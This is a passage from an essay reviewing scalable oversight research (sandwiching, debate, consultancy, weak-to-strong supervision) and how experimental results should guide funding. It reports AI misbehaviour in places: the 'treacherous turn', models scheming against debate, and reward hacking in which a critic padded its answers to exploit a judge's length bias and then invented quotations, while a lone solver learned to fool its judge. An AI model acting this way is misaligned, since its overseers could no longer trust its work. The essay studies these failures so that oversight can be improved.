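# How sandwiching experiments should guide investment in AI oversight research

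## What oversight experiments measure and which decisions they inform

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems on tasks the supervisor cannot reliably judge alone. Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that rate well. When raters can no longer tell good work from bad, training rewards whatever looks good to them. This is already a practical problem. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report AI writing 75% or more of their new code, and argue that the volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers well before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand.

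Researchers have proposed several remedies, most of which use AI to help with the judging, and have tested some of them on tasks where someone better informed can check the outcome. Laboratories, nonprofits and funders must then decide whether to increase or cut the staff and money for a line of research. People disagree about how much the test results should count in that decision.

### A medical question that doctors can check

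Suppose someone with no medical training has a sudden, severe headache and asks a chatbot what might be wrong and whether to go to hospital. The chatbot has learned from more medical research than any one doctor has, but also from plenty of outdated findings and uninformed online discussion. The patient can question it, ask twice and look for contradictions but, unlike a doctor, lacks the knowledge to tell a sound answer from a fluent wrong one.

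Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use medical advice to illustrate an experimental design from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some crucial skill or knowledge. The model has most of what the task requires but does not reliably apply it. The experts could judge the work themselves. The non-experts try to get dependable answers from the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written, and the experts grade the answers only at the end.

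In a full sandwiching experiment, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they believe it performs well. The experts then compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. The researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the cycle until they can say whether any method of that type is good enough, and if not, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are. Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version, with a fixed model and exam-style questions whose answer key replaced the experts.

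The experimenter must know the answer because the non-expert's confidence doesn't show whether they got it right. People whom a method has made more confident in wrong answers feel much as they would if it had worked. The non-expert must also not see the answer key, because then the experiment wouldn't test the method.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, came close to running a medical sandwiching experiment, though their interest was in healthcare. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public, some of whom could consult a language model while the others used whatever they normally would at home. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9%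 of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the group without them. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, and neither had any way of knowing which advice was right.

Those models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. The gap between the percentages still matters for interpreting oversight experiments, because sandwiching measures what a person can get out of a model, which is different from what the model can do alone.

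### Protocols and comparison conditions

Debate is the most studied oversight protocol. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a less able judge picks a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only that point, without weighing everything else about the two places. The approach assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. In most later experiments, researchers assign the debaters opposing answers.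 The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers debate one of the most promising candidates for scalable oversight.

Testing whether the opposing debater helps requires a condition without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge questions the adviser and then decides. The researchers meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones. The even split also means that the judge starts with both answers equally likely, as in a debate.

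In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed it as a stronger baseline, arguing that an adviser trained to be as convincing as possible will pick the correct side whenever that side is easier to argue. A commenter on the post objected that consultancy doesn't guarantee this, since a non-expert who never sees the two cases side by side may find either one plausible.

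Whether debate looks successful can depend on the baseline. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of consultancy, with language models in every role. The adviser chooses which answer to argue for in open consultancy and is assigned one in the other kind. When the adviser could choose, it picked the correct answer on 88% of the reading questions where only it had the text. A judge who always agreed with the adviser would therefore score 88% on those questions under open consultancy and 50% under assigned consultancy, so a debate score of 80% would beat only the assigned baseline. But that judge would never catch a mistake, and catching mistakes is the purpose of oversight, so judge accuracy should be measured separately on the questions where the adviser is wrong. Kenton and colleagues also tested the simplest baseline,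 in which the judge answers without help.

In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model labels a set of examples, a stronger model trains on those labels alone, and the experimenter checks whether the stronger model ends up better than the weaker one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set-up and explains that it might work because the stronger model may already have the relevant knowledge, so the labels only have to draw it out. But the stronger model may also just learn to copy the weaker model's errors.

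### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues score the outcome as the performance gap recovered (PGR), which requires three measurements on the same task: the weak supervisor's performance, the strong model's performance when trained on the supervisor's labels, and the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels instead.

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (fully supervised strong model − weak supervisor)

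If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 70% and the fully supervised strong model 80%, then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches the supervisor, negative if it does worse, and 1 if weak labels work as well as correct ones.

The ratio does not show the size of the gap. Scores of 60%, 62% and 61% also give 0.5, but the whole effect is one percentage point and may be noise. PGR also does not measure safety directly, since the student in the first example still gets three answers in ten wrong. The denominator requires correct labels, so experimenters can calculate PGR only on tasks where they did not need the weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that such labels will not exist for superhuman work that people cannot evaluate.

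### Decisions and resources

Results like these can help a laboratory or funder decide whether to start, expand, pause or drop an oversight agenda, meaning a sustained research programme built on one approach, such as debate. These decisions require different strengths of evidence. A plausible argument and a cheap pilot may be enough to start. Expanding requires evidence of an advantage over a fair baseline, or at least a specific reason to think a larger study would find one. Pausing halts new work but keeps the code, the data and some of the people who understand them, which makes it suitable when today's models are too weak for a proper test. Dropping an agenda ends the programme and disperses the team, which is hard to undo, so a disappointing experiment can justify a pause without being a good reason to drop the agenda.

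Oversight experiments use very different amounts of researchers' time, computing and money. Bowman and colleagues hired ten participants and used 100 questions per task. Michael and colleagues needed 19 people and about seven months of data collection. Kenton and colleagues replaced the people with models and made roughly five million model calls. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two staff members spent seven days on weak-to-strong methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. A group of AI agents then raised the PGR to 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000 in model use and training. That spending replaced work that would otherwise have taken researchers' time. A funder might reasonably pay for more such experiments because they have become cheap, even if it is no more or less confident that weak-to-strong supervision will work on the systems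 that matter.

Whether a method worked in a test is a separate question from whether to spend more on it, though people often confuse the two. Kenton and colleagues answer them differently. On tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. The researchers wrote that a clear win over that baseline would have been strong evidence for debate, and that they had not found one. They remained optimistic because they had only prompted the models to debate, not trained them to, and because the judge models' earlier training probably favoured answering questions directly. That position is consistent, but an advocate could hold it indefinitely because there will always be some condition nobody has tried. It is more convincing when the advocate names an experiment that would change their mind.

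An oversight method can also work without justifying investment in extending it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared open consultancy with a form of debate in which a critic assesses another model's answer. The judge did better with the critic in three of five model pairings. Yet removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, and a single critique supplied most of the benefit at lower cost. On this evidence, funding longer debates at the point of judging would be a poor use of money. The paper left open whether rebuttals matter when models train on debate.

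### Evidence by analogy

Oversight experiments cannot use the systems that oversight is ultimately for, which makes it harder to decide what to spend. Those systems either do not exist yet or do work that nobody can check, whereas an experiment needs known correct answers to score its results. Every experiment therefore relies on stand-ins. A layperson stands in for an expert whom AI has surpassed, a small model for a human supervisor, or access to a hidden text for superior knowledge.

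These stand-ins can make a method look more effective than it would be in the situations they represent. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, and so at reproducing human mistakes, whereas the strong models in their experiments had no comparable practice at imitating weak ones. They add that the training data already contained human-level answers to many of the test tasks, which may make that knowledge easier to elicit than superhuman knowledge. Experiments that hide a text from the judge may also overstate how well a method works, because a debater can close that gap by quoting the right passage, while a gap in reasoning ability may be harder to close.

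Oversight experiments can make a method look worse than it is. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. The researchers suggested that the model might not yet argue or deceive well enough for the difference to appear.

More capable models will remove some of these distortions, but when a model surpasses every expert, there is usually no answer key to grade against. The main exceptions are tasks that a computer can check, such as code and logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues used these, and they describe transfer to less checkable work as a hypothesis. In an October 2026 review of the field, Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using these protocols in production, so there is not yet a public record of which experiments predicted how the protocols perform in use.

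## The case for running oversight experiments on today's models

Ajeya Cotra made the original case for these experiments in March 2021, when she worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The medical example was hers, and it was about GPT-3, then one of the strongest language models. GPT-3 probably contained enough medical information to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it was trained to continue text as people on the internet would, so someone who described their symptoms might get the kind of reply a random forum user would write. Cotra asked how people with less medical information than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell when they had it.

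### Practice on a smaller version of the problem

In the long run, people will probably need to supervise models that know more than anyone does. In 2021 some models already knew more than some people about some subjects. Cotra proposed having those people supervise such a model as a small version of the later problem. Engineers make much of their progress by building prototypes and revising them, and she wanted alignment research to work the same way.

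Cotra wanted these experiments to use what she called fuzzy tasks, where no simple rule can score the output, such as giving advice, summarising or translating. Playing the board game Go does not qualify. The program AlphaGo Zero makes moves that top players might not recognise as good, but nobody needs to judge them because wins and losses are enough to train it. In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers first train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code then try to train it to the same standard. In another, people who know only English or only French supervise translation between the two languages with at most a dictionary. She also wanted researchers to show that the overseers' workload would not grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times larger.

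The nearest thing to this in 2021 was an OpenAI project, led by Paul Christiano, that used human ratings to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than the ones the posters had written, but raters could still judge them, so the project was only a partial example. Much of what the team learned was practical. It got better results by training the raters, checking their work, combining their ratings carefully and asking them easier questions. When it pushed the model too hard towards high predicted ratings, the summaries became repetitive and sometimes offensive, so the team had to penalise the model for straying too far from human writing. Cotra hoped that more work of this kind would expose such problems while researchers still had time to study them and models were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

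Cotra was more cautious about the worst case, a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well because it knows it is in training, then causes harm once deployed. She considered it a weakness that none of her proposed projects targeted this problem specifically, and was very uncertain how much they would help. She expected milder forms of treachery to appear first, where researchers could study them, and thought much of the risk came from more ordinary failures. She added that no other line of work with room for many people tackled treachery directly either. That is a reason to prefer these experiments to the alternatives, but a good result in one of them shouldn't reassure us about treachery. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, who work mainly on theory, had further doubts, including that training on human approval would favour answers that only look good.

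Sandwiching also needs experts who can outperform the model. Cotra argued that if the same aids worked in several subjects, and for overseers of different ability, there would be no particular reason for them to fail just as models surpassed the best experts. This is plausible for models slightly better than the experts, but much less so for models that are far better. She suggested a check for models that have surpassed the experts, using the example of picking stocks. A group of hedge fund analysts and a group of ordinary people would each train a model with the same AI help. If the help worked, the overseers' own expertise should hardly matter and the two models should behave alike.

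Cotra was speaking for herself. She wrote that Open Philanthropy was very uncertain whether to prioritise this work, where to house it and how to structure the grants, and that it was not inviting applications. When a reader asked why, she explained that nobody had yet worked out how promoting such research compared with other uses of the organisation's time and money. Christiano thought this was among the best kinds of alignment research for large numbers of people to do, but that he would achieve more by working on theory.

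### Choosing a worthwhile project

Another researcher followed up Cotra's proposal with criteria for a good sandwiching project and scored an example project idea out of five on each. In the example, a model answers questions about a document almost as long as the model can take in, while each person labelling its answers sees only a snippet of about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

| Criterion | How the example does | Score |
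|---|---|---|
| A trustworthy measure of success | People who can read the whole document check the answers | 5 |
| A model that can beat its labellers | It can, but only because of an artificial limit on what they see, and questions hard enough to be interesting may defeat it | 3 |
| Room to improve on ordinary methods | The model may do nearly as well with no special training, or with training on short documents only | 2 |
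| A simple plan that is likely to work | Train models to find supporting passages and judge them | 4 |

The third and most demanding criterion is that ordinary training should fall short mainly because it rewards the wrong thing, not because the model lacks ability. Ideally, a larger model trained in the ordinary way would do no better, which would show that supervision was holding the smaller one back. The researcher also accepted a weaker version, in which a larger model helps but so does better supervision of the same model. The Reddit project met only the weaker version, and so would the document example.

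The plan came from William Saunders, another alignment researcher. One model learns to judge whether a passage supports an answer, a second searches the whole document for the passage most likely to convince the first, and a third picks the answer with the best support. This could go wrong when a passage misleads out of context. It could also go wrong when a question depends on facts from several places, and unfortunately those are the questions that make the task interesting.

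The example also shows that the criteria can conflict. Hiding text gives a clean measure and guarantees that the model has an advantage, but the advantage is artificial. Labellers who lack expertise in law or medicine would make a more realistic test, but the researcher worried that models might not yet be good enough for it. Models have improved so much since then that the harder problem now is probably finding tasks where ordinary methods still fall short and experts can still check the result. A funder can check whether a proposed task leaves room for improvement by asking for the ordinary methods' scores before paying for the full experiment. If those scores are already close to the ceiling, a null result would be very little evidence about the new method.

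### A design that other researchers could repeat

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues turned Cotra's proposal into a repeatable cycle in which non-experts attempt a task and experts grade the result. The goal is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without the experts' verdict, on many kinds of task and with increasingly capable models. A record of such successes would justify trusting the method where no expert can check it.

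They also proposed a way to tell misalignment from inability. A model counts as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as showing it some good examples or fine-tuning it on them, makes it perform well. If it is capable in this sense but does badly when simply asked, it is misaligned on that task. Researchers can measure this gap in an ordinary model, so Bowman and colleagues could claim that progress on oversight was measurable before any system broadly exceeded people. In their own trial, people using an unreliable chatbot beat both the chatbot and their own unaided scores. The trial was meant to show that suitable tasks already existed, and they said explicitly that it did not justify relying on simple conversation to oversee more capable systems.

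In that simplified trial, participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it or look inside it. Bowman and colleagues argued that a success under this restriction is nearly as good as a success in the full design, because people would still have got reliable answers from the model. A failure would be weaker evidence, because the restriction rules out many methods that might have worked. They recommended starting with simplified experiments and removing the simplifications as it became clear which techniques showed promise.

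A more serious compromise was that participants saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them find out which strategies worked. Real overseers would not have the answers and would have to decide for themselves when a method was reliable enough to use. Bowman and colleagues planned to let participants practise on a different task in later work. They also thought debate suited the design well, because one debater has to defend a wrong answer. Even a normally helpful model then produces misleading arguments, which gives the overseers a more realistic challenge.

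Neither Cotra nor Samuel Bowman, the study's lead author, appears to have withdrawn the view since. When Cotra later described how naive training methods could lead to an AI takeover, a reader asked whether she had changed her mind about sandwiching. She replied that she was still fairly optimistic, and that careful versions of debate and similar methods could make a real difference and could be tested this way. Sandwiching does not come up in her long interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, published in February 2026. She talked instead about using early, very capable AI systems to help align their successors, and said a crucial step was working out how people could come to rely on those systems' output. That is still an oversight problem, but she no longer proposed studying it with laypeople and chatbots.

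Bowman's emphasis moved further in a 2025 post for Anthropic, where he listed existing forms of scalable oversight among several ingredients of training and made repeated audits of the model the main safeguard. He believed this could almost entirely remove the risk of unknowingly giving misaligned systems of roughly expert ability the chance to do severe harm, even without further breakthroughs. This is consistent with his 2022 claim that progress can be measured, but if he is right about audits, better oversight methods are less urgent for systems at that level than they seemed in 2022.

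### Experiments as an investment in skills and tools

The strongest case for experimenting early does not depend on the results holding for later models. Cotra expected successful oversight to involve learning from human feedback and using AI to improve human judgement. How well that works probably depends on many small decisions, such as who the judges are, how much practice they get, what they are asked and how their answers are combined. A team that has already made those decisions several times will have working software and people who know what tends to go wrong. Cotra thought most of this would be developed eventually anyway, but that having it sooner could matter a lot if powerful AI arrived quickly.

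She guessed that discovering or verifying a long-term solution to alignment accounted for between a third and three quarters of the value of this work. The rest would come from know-how and from having more helpful AI systems in the years before much more powerful ones arrive. These are one person's guesses, but even at the high end of her range, a disappointing result would leave about a quarter of the value intact.

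Running these experiments also trains researchers. Cotra thought a strong software engineer could retrain in six to twelve months and then work under a lead researcher, whereas theoretical work needed a rarer kind of talent. She also argued that the first people to enter a field can make it more valuable for others to follow, because a field with almost nobody in it has no mentors, no experienced staff to hire and no audience for its results. She believed experimental alignment research was near that stage in 2021.

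Later oversight research gives this some support. Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 did the debating, but the consultancy condition they devised became a standard comparison that Kenton and colleagues, and then Elasky and colleagues, built on. So far, though, the documented benefit has been to other experimenters rather than to production systems.

This argument supports almost any experiment, because almost any experiment teaches the people who run it something. It therefore can't be used to choose between experiments or to decide when to stop. A funder who accepts it should still ask what code, data and trained staff would be left if the result were null, and whether a cheaper project would leave the same. Some skills also go out of date. Tricks for prompting GPT-3 are of little use now, while experience in training human judges or designing a fair baseline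 has probably lasted better.

### Whether companies would do the work anyway

Cotra accepted that companies would do some of this research without encouragement, because they want useful models, but thought commercial pressure pushed them towards a different version. A company does best to pick tasks where matching human work is good enough or a computer can score the output, hire the most expert overseers it can afford, and use whatever shortcuts a particular product allows. Researchers who use sandwiching deliberately give up the best overseers and look for methods that work across subjects, which makes the job much harder than a product requires.

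Her example was the Reddit project, which Christiano had led because of concerns about long-term risk. She thought it reasonably likely that nothing of similar scale and quality would otherwise have appeared for another year or so. If she was right, the project gave the field the method about a year early, which is valuable, but much less so than giving it a method it would otherwise never have had.

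Events since then suggest that the objection was half right. Training on human feedback became standard in commercial products, and outside funders no longer need to promote it. Companies have had less commercial incentive to work on the harder part, supervising models on work the overseer cannot judge, but they have still paid for much of the research. Bowman and colleagues worked mostly at Anthropic, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, and Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. An outside funder therefore has to consider what those companies' safety teams would do anyway, as well as what the market would reward.

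Cotra now doubts that the companies will do enough safety work when it matters most. She told 80,000 Hours that once AI can do most AI research, competition will probably keep them from moving much of that labour to safety. She suggested that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able researchers might have only 100 working on safety.

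## The case for waiting for stronger models or using people in their place

Cotra wanted researchers to begin with the models they had. A common reply is that debate is supposed to work when the debaters argue well, so an experiment with poor debaters does not test it. If neither model can find the flaw in the other's case, the judge's mistakes are mostly evidence about those two models.

Michael and colleagues may have found no advantage for debate with GPT-4 because it debated poorly. When people debated, judges who had not read the story chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy. With GPT-4, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. Judges rated GPT-4 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. GPT-4 was also bad at misleading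 judges as a consultant, which left little for an opponent to correct. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

In 2023 Jan Leike, then joint head of OpenAI's Superalignment team, guessed that outsiders had heard so little about debate and similar methods because researchers were not very interested in more toy tasks or human-only studies, and because language models were not good enough to do much beyond writing critiques. OpenAI had tried a little of this in the early days of GPT-4. He added that most people working on the problem rarely posted on the forums where he was answering questions. Only the weakness of the models is an argument for waiting. Given the other reasons, a funder in 2023 could not infer from the lack of published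 results that debate had been tried properly and had failed. Leike still expected scalable oversight to play a large part in aligning AI systems that could do alignment research at roughly human level.

### Anthropic's 2023 debate project

Anthropic's earlier attempts at debate had gone badly because the models did not engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. The team therefore first asked whether models at the level of Claude 2, the company's main model in 2023, were good enough for this kind of research (Radhakrishnan, 2023, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*).

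The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long stories, and the team cut the choices to two per question. The debater could read the story, while the judge, also a model, saw only the question, the two answers and an argument for each. Software checked every quotation against the story, and the team told the judge to trust only verified quotations. To avoid the earlier failure, the team dropped the back-and-forth. Each side wrote a single opening statement without seeing the other's and tried to anticipate objections. Radhakrishnan thought this kept many of the benefits of debate, but it also meant that neither side could point out a specific false claim the other had made.

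Reinforcement learning is slow and expensive, so the team first tested models with no debate training. Claude 2 had to produce reasonable arguments for both answers, without refusing to defend the wrong one. A debater had to win more often when it used the most convincing of several drafts, which would suggest that training could also raise its win rate. A judge that read the arguments had to beat a "blind" judge that saw only the question and answers, even when the blind judge could reason step by step. The models did well enough for the team to go ahead with training.

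In training, the debater wrote an argument for each answer and earned more reward the more strongly the judge favoured that answer. The team trained the judge at the same time to predict the correct answers. They used 1,586 questions for training and held out 500 to measure accuracy.

| Training step | Judge that read the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
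| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge trained on the same questions and did not improve, so the other judge had probably not just learned to guess from the wording. The debaters also improved, by 100 Elo points according to Bowman (2023) in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Elo is a rating system from chess, and a 100-point gain means that an improved debater would beat an unimproved one about 64% of the time.

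The accuracy figures average over debaters of every strength, so the rise from 73.1% to 77.7% reflects the judge's training. When Radhakrishnan plotted accuracy against debater strength, he found no strong effect. This test was more important because debate can only be a long-term approach to oversight if it keeps working, and preferably improves, as debaters become more capable. He doubted that the result should count heavily against debate and thought the limits of current models more likely explained it.

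Radhakrishnan concluded that the protocol had shown enough promise in a simple, constrained setting for Anthropic to continue with it. The main bottleneck he named was a shortage of tasks and data. He wanted to train a judge on several tasks with known answers, freeze it, and then train debaters on a new task to see whether the judge would become reliable on that task too. He also proposed using human judges and testing whether debate would still work if the models were scheming against it.

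Within about a year, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the missing effect on the same kind of hidden-story question. The researchers trained a Llama model to debate and a separate judge to give well-calibrated probabilities. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reported that judges became more accurate as debaters became stronger, and that debate was the only protocol they tested with a significant effect of this kind. Anthropic was therefore right not to give up on debate after the 2023 result. It is less clear whether Radhakrishnan was also right to blame the models, because the later study changed the judge and the training method as well as the debater.

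### Using people instead

Researchers who don't want to wait for stronger models can have people play the models' roles. Irving and Askell (2019), then at OpenAI, argued for this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, when real debates in ordinary language were well beyond any AI system. They wanted to know whether people are good enough judges for debate to reward honesty, and thought researchers could study this without waiting for machine learning, by having two people debate and a third judge. They argued that findings about judges would remain useful even if another method replaced debate, because people would stay the same even if the algorithms changed.

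Suitable tasks are hard to find. Any sandwiching experiment needs a known answer and a gap in knowledge. A debate between people must also have a plausible false answer and some facts that the judge can check, and the full argument should be too long to fit into the debate. The task must also avoid "tells", which are signs of lying that a person would show and an AI would not. In one prototype, two debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won in informal play. But a judge could undermine the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which is easy for someone describing a real picture and hard for someone inventing one.

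Irving and Askell worried mainly that experiments would make a method look better than it is. Subject experts may be unpractised at lying or dislike it. If so, honest debaters would win for a reason that would not apply to a trained AI. Irving and Askell expected alignment to become harder as systems became more capable, so they thought a failure might be easier to believe than a success. They also hoped that comparisons, such as one debate format reliably beating another, would carry over better than absolute scores.

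Their own trials show that a failed experiment can also mislead. In an informal debate on theoretical computer science, the judge picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected it but did not know what the judge was thinking. In the next debate they let judges ask questions, and every judge identified the honest debater. Michael and colleagues had similar trouble with more practised debaters. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had failed to present important evidence.

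UK AISI still wants researchers to test oversight protocols with human participants wherever language models cannot yet carry them out. In *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, it suggests running prover-estimator debate with people. In this protocol, one participant breaks a claim into smaller claims, another estimates how likely each is to be true, and the first chooses which to examine further. AISI also suggests measuring whether small changes in the input produce very different verdicts. The Alignment Project has since chosen its first 60 grantees, and its total funding, which is for alignment research generally, has reached £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

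A third suggestion is to repeat OpenAI's human experiments with cross-examination, which OpenAI had introduced to stop debaters from winning through ambiguous language. AISI notes that cross-examination relies on snapshots of a debater's state of mind, which experimenters cannot fully reproduce with people. They can save and copy a model exactly, so a capable model should be a better participant than a person.

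Human experiments are most informative about the judge. They can show which arguments mislead people and whether practice helps. In a third of the mistaken verdicts in human debates, for example, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the judge's latest reasoning. Requiring another round might prevent some of these errors, whether the debaters are people or models.

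People are a poor guide to what a model will learn to do after many thousands of rewarded attempts. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters might have missed winning dishonest strategies. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model solve maths problems during training while another criticised the solutions and a weaker model judged. The judge favoured long answers, so when there was no length limit, the critic wrote more and more until it won almost every time. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution it was attacking.

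Even the best human debaters are now less persuasive than an AI can be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. AI systems moved people's views on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than these debaters did. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length and the debaters had received extra coaching. Human debaters may therefore still be reasonable stand-ins for AI in debates with tight word limits, but probably not where the AI can write at any length. Because the policy questions had no correct answers, the study cannot show whether greater persuasiveness would help the honest side of a debate or the dishonest one.

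### Which reasons for waiting have expired

Models now argue well enough that Claude 2's difficulty with several rounds of argument is no longer a reason to leave out rebuttals. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, won 51.2% of 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced human debaters.

Training also works better than it did. Kenton and colleagues compared their solver and critic with a solver trained only on the weak judge's verdicts. The lone solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell as training went on. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held steady. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the remaining gap. That gap is measured from the lone solver's peak, whereas Burns and colleagues start from the weak supervisor's own score, so the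 percentages are not comparable. Two points is a small gain, but the steadiness is valuable because on tasks without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

Tool use was once another obstacle. In 2023 Bowman wanted debaters to support their claims with evidence such as scientific papers or code that the judge could run. Current models routinely do this as agents, so researchers can test debates in which both sides investigate a question instead of quoting from a story the judge cannot see. Bowman also put off debates on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4 with web search scored 39%, until better models were available, and they have been for some time.

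The best reason for using people has changed since 2019, when they filled in for AI debaters that did not yet exist. Researchers now need them mainly as judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. Among the weaker model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the models already knew most of the answers and the researchers had arranged for about half of the people to start with a mistaken belief. Still, model judges are evidently not a safe substitute for people. Human judges are also far from providing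 reliable oversight, since guessing between the two answers would give 50% accuracy.

Finding good tasks remains hard, and waiting will make it harder. *When does debate help a weak judge?* abandoned several datasets because too many of the answer labels were wrong, and found that its models had already reached the ceiling on four others. Stronger models will reach the ceiling on more datasets. They also won't supply an answer key for value judgements or open-ended research, and Kenton and colleagues regard whether their result transfers to such work as the most important open question about it. Delay also does harm, and how much depends on how soon developers will need the method.

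There is still a case for waiting when a protocol needs a skill that the available models clearly lack. But for many researchers, the models they need already exist, and they lack access or computing power. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to carry out prover-estimator debate. They mostly used a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. When they tried one with eight billion, 120 rounds of training took four days. A funder could help such a group more by paying for computing than by telling it to wait.

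### When weakness becomes an excuse

Guan and Hou's models did not learn the protocol. They often broke a claim into smaller ones that had little to do with it, the probability estimates stayed close to 50%, and training hardly changed the behaviour of the model making the claims. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what the models learn in training, and deny that scale explains it. But they also list small models among their limitations and suggest that more advanced ones may be necessary. Their transcripts support this second explanation, that the models were too weak, better than the first. If the models could not break a claim into relevant parts, the experiment never got far enough for the protocol's incentives to matter.

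That diagnosis is reasonable because the evidence for weakness is separate from the disappointing score. Without such evidence, researchers could explain away any null result by saying the models are too weak, and could say it again with each new generation of models. They can use other explanations in the same way. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used much stronger debaters, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. As a low-compute substitute for training, the group sampled many arguments and favoured the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally helped, but selecting the critic's strongest arguments made no clear difference. The group suggested that the questions might have been too easy, or that it had not pushed the model proposing the answers hard enough. Either could be true, and the group plans to look for harder settings.

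An advocate can rule out such excuses by saying beforehand how capable the models must be, how the experimenters will measure that without looking at the debate results, and what should happen once the models qualify. The advocate could start from Elasky and colleagues' proposal to measure, before using debate, whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Debate helped in their experiments when both were true. In the two model pairings where it did nothing, any advantage the critic had over the judge was within the margin of error, and the judge checked much less once a critic was involved. They tested only five pairings, so someone should test the rule on new ones.

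To use illustrative numbers, an advocate might predict that debate will beat open consultancy by at least five percentage points on a new task if the critic beats the judge by ten points when each works alone and the judge checks most of the critic's claims. If the models don't meet these conditions, a null result is a reason to pause. If they do and debate still doesn't help, the result counts against debate on that kind of task, and the advocate can't add stricter conditions afterwards.

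Researchers can also test whether debate failed because the debaters were too weak, without waiting for new models. They can keep the judge and questions fixed and run the same protocol with existing debaters of varying strength. If weakness is the problem, the benefit of debate should grow as the debaters get stronger. If the benefit stays flat while the debaters become much better at the task, a still stronger model is unlikely to make debate work, and the case for funding that experiment is poor.

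## The case for putting theory before small experiments

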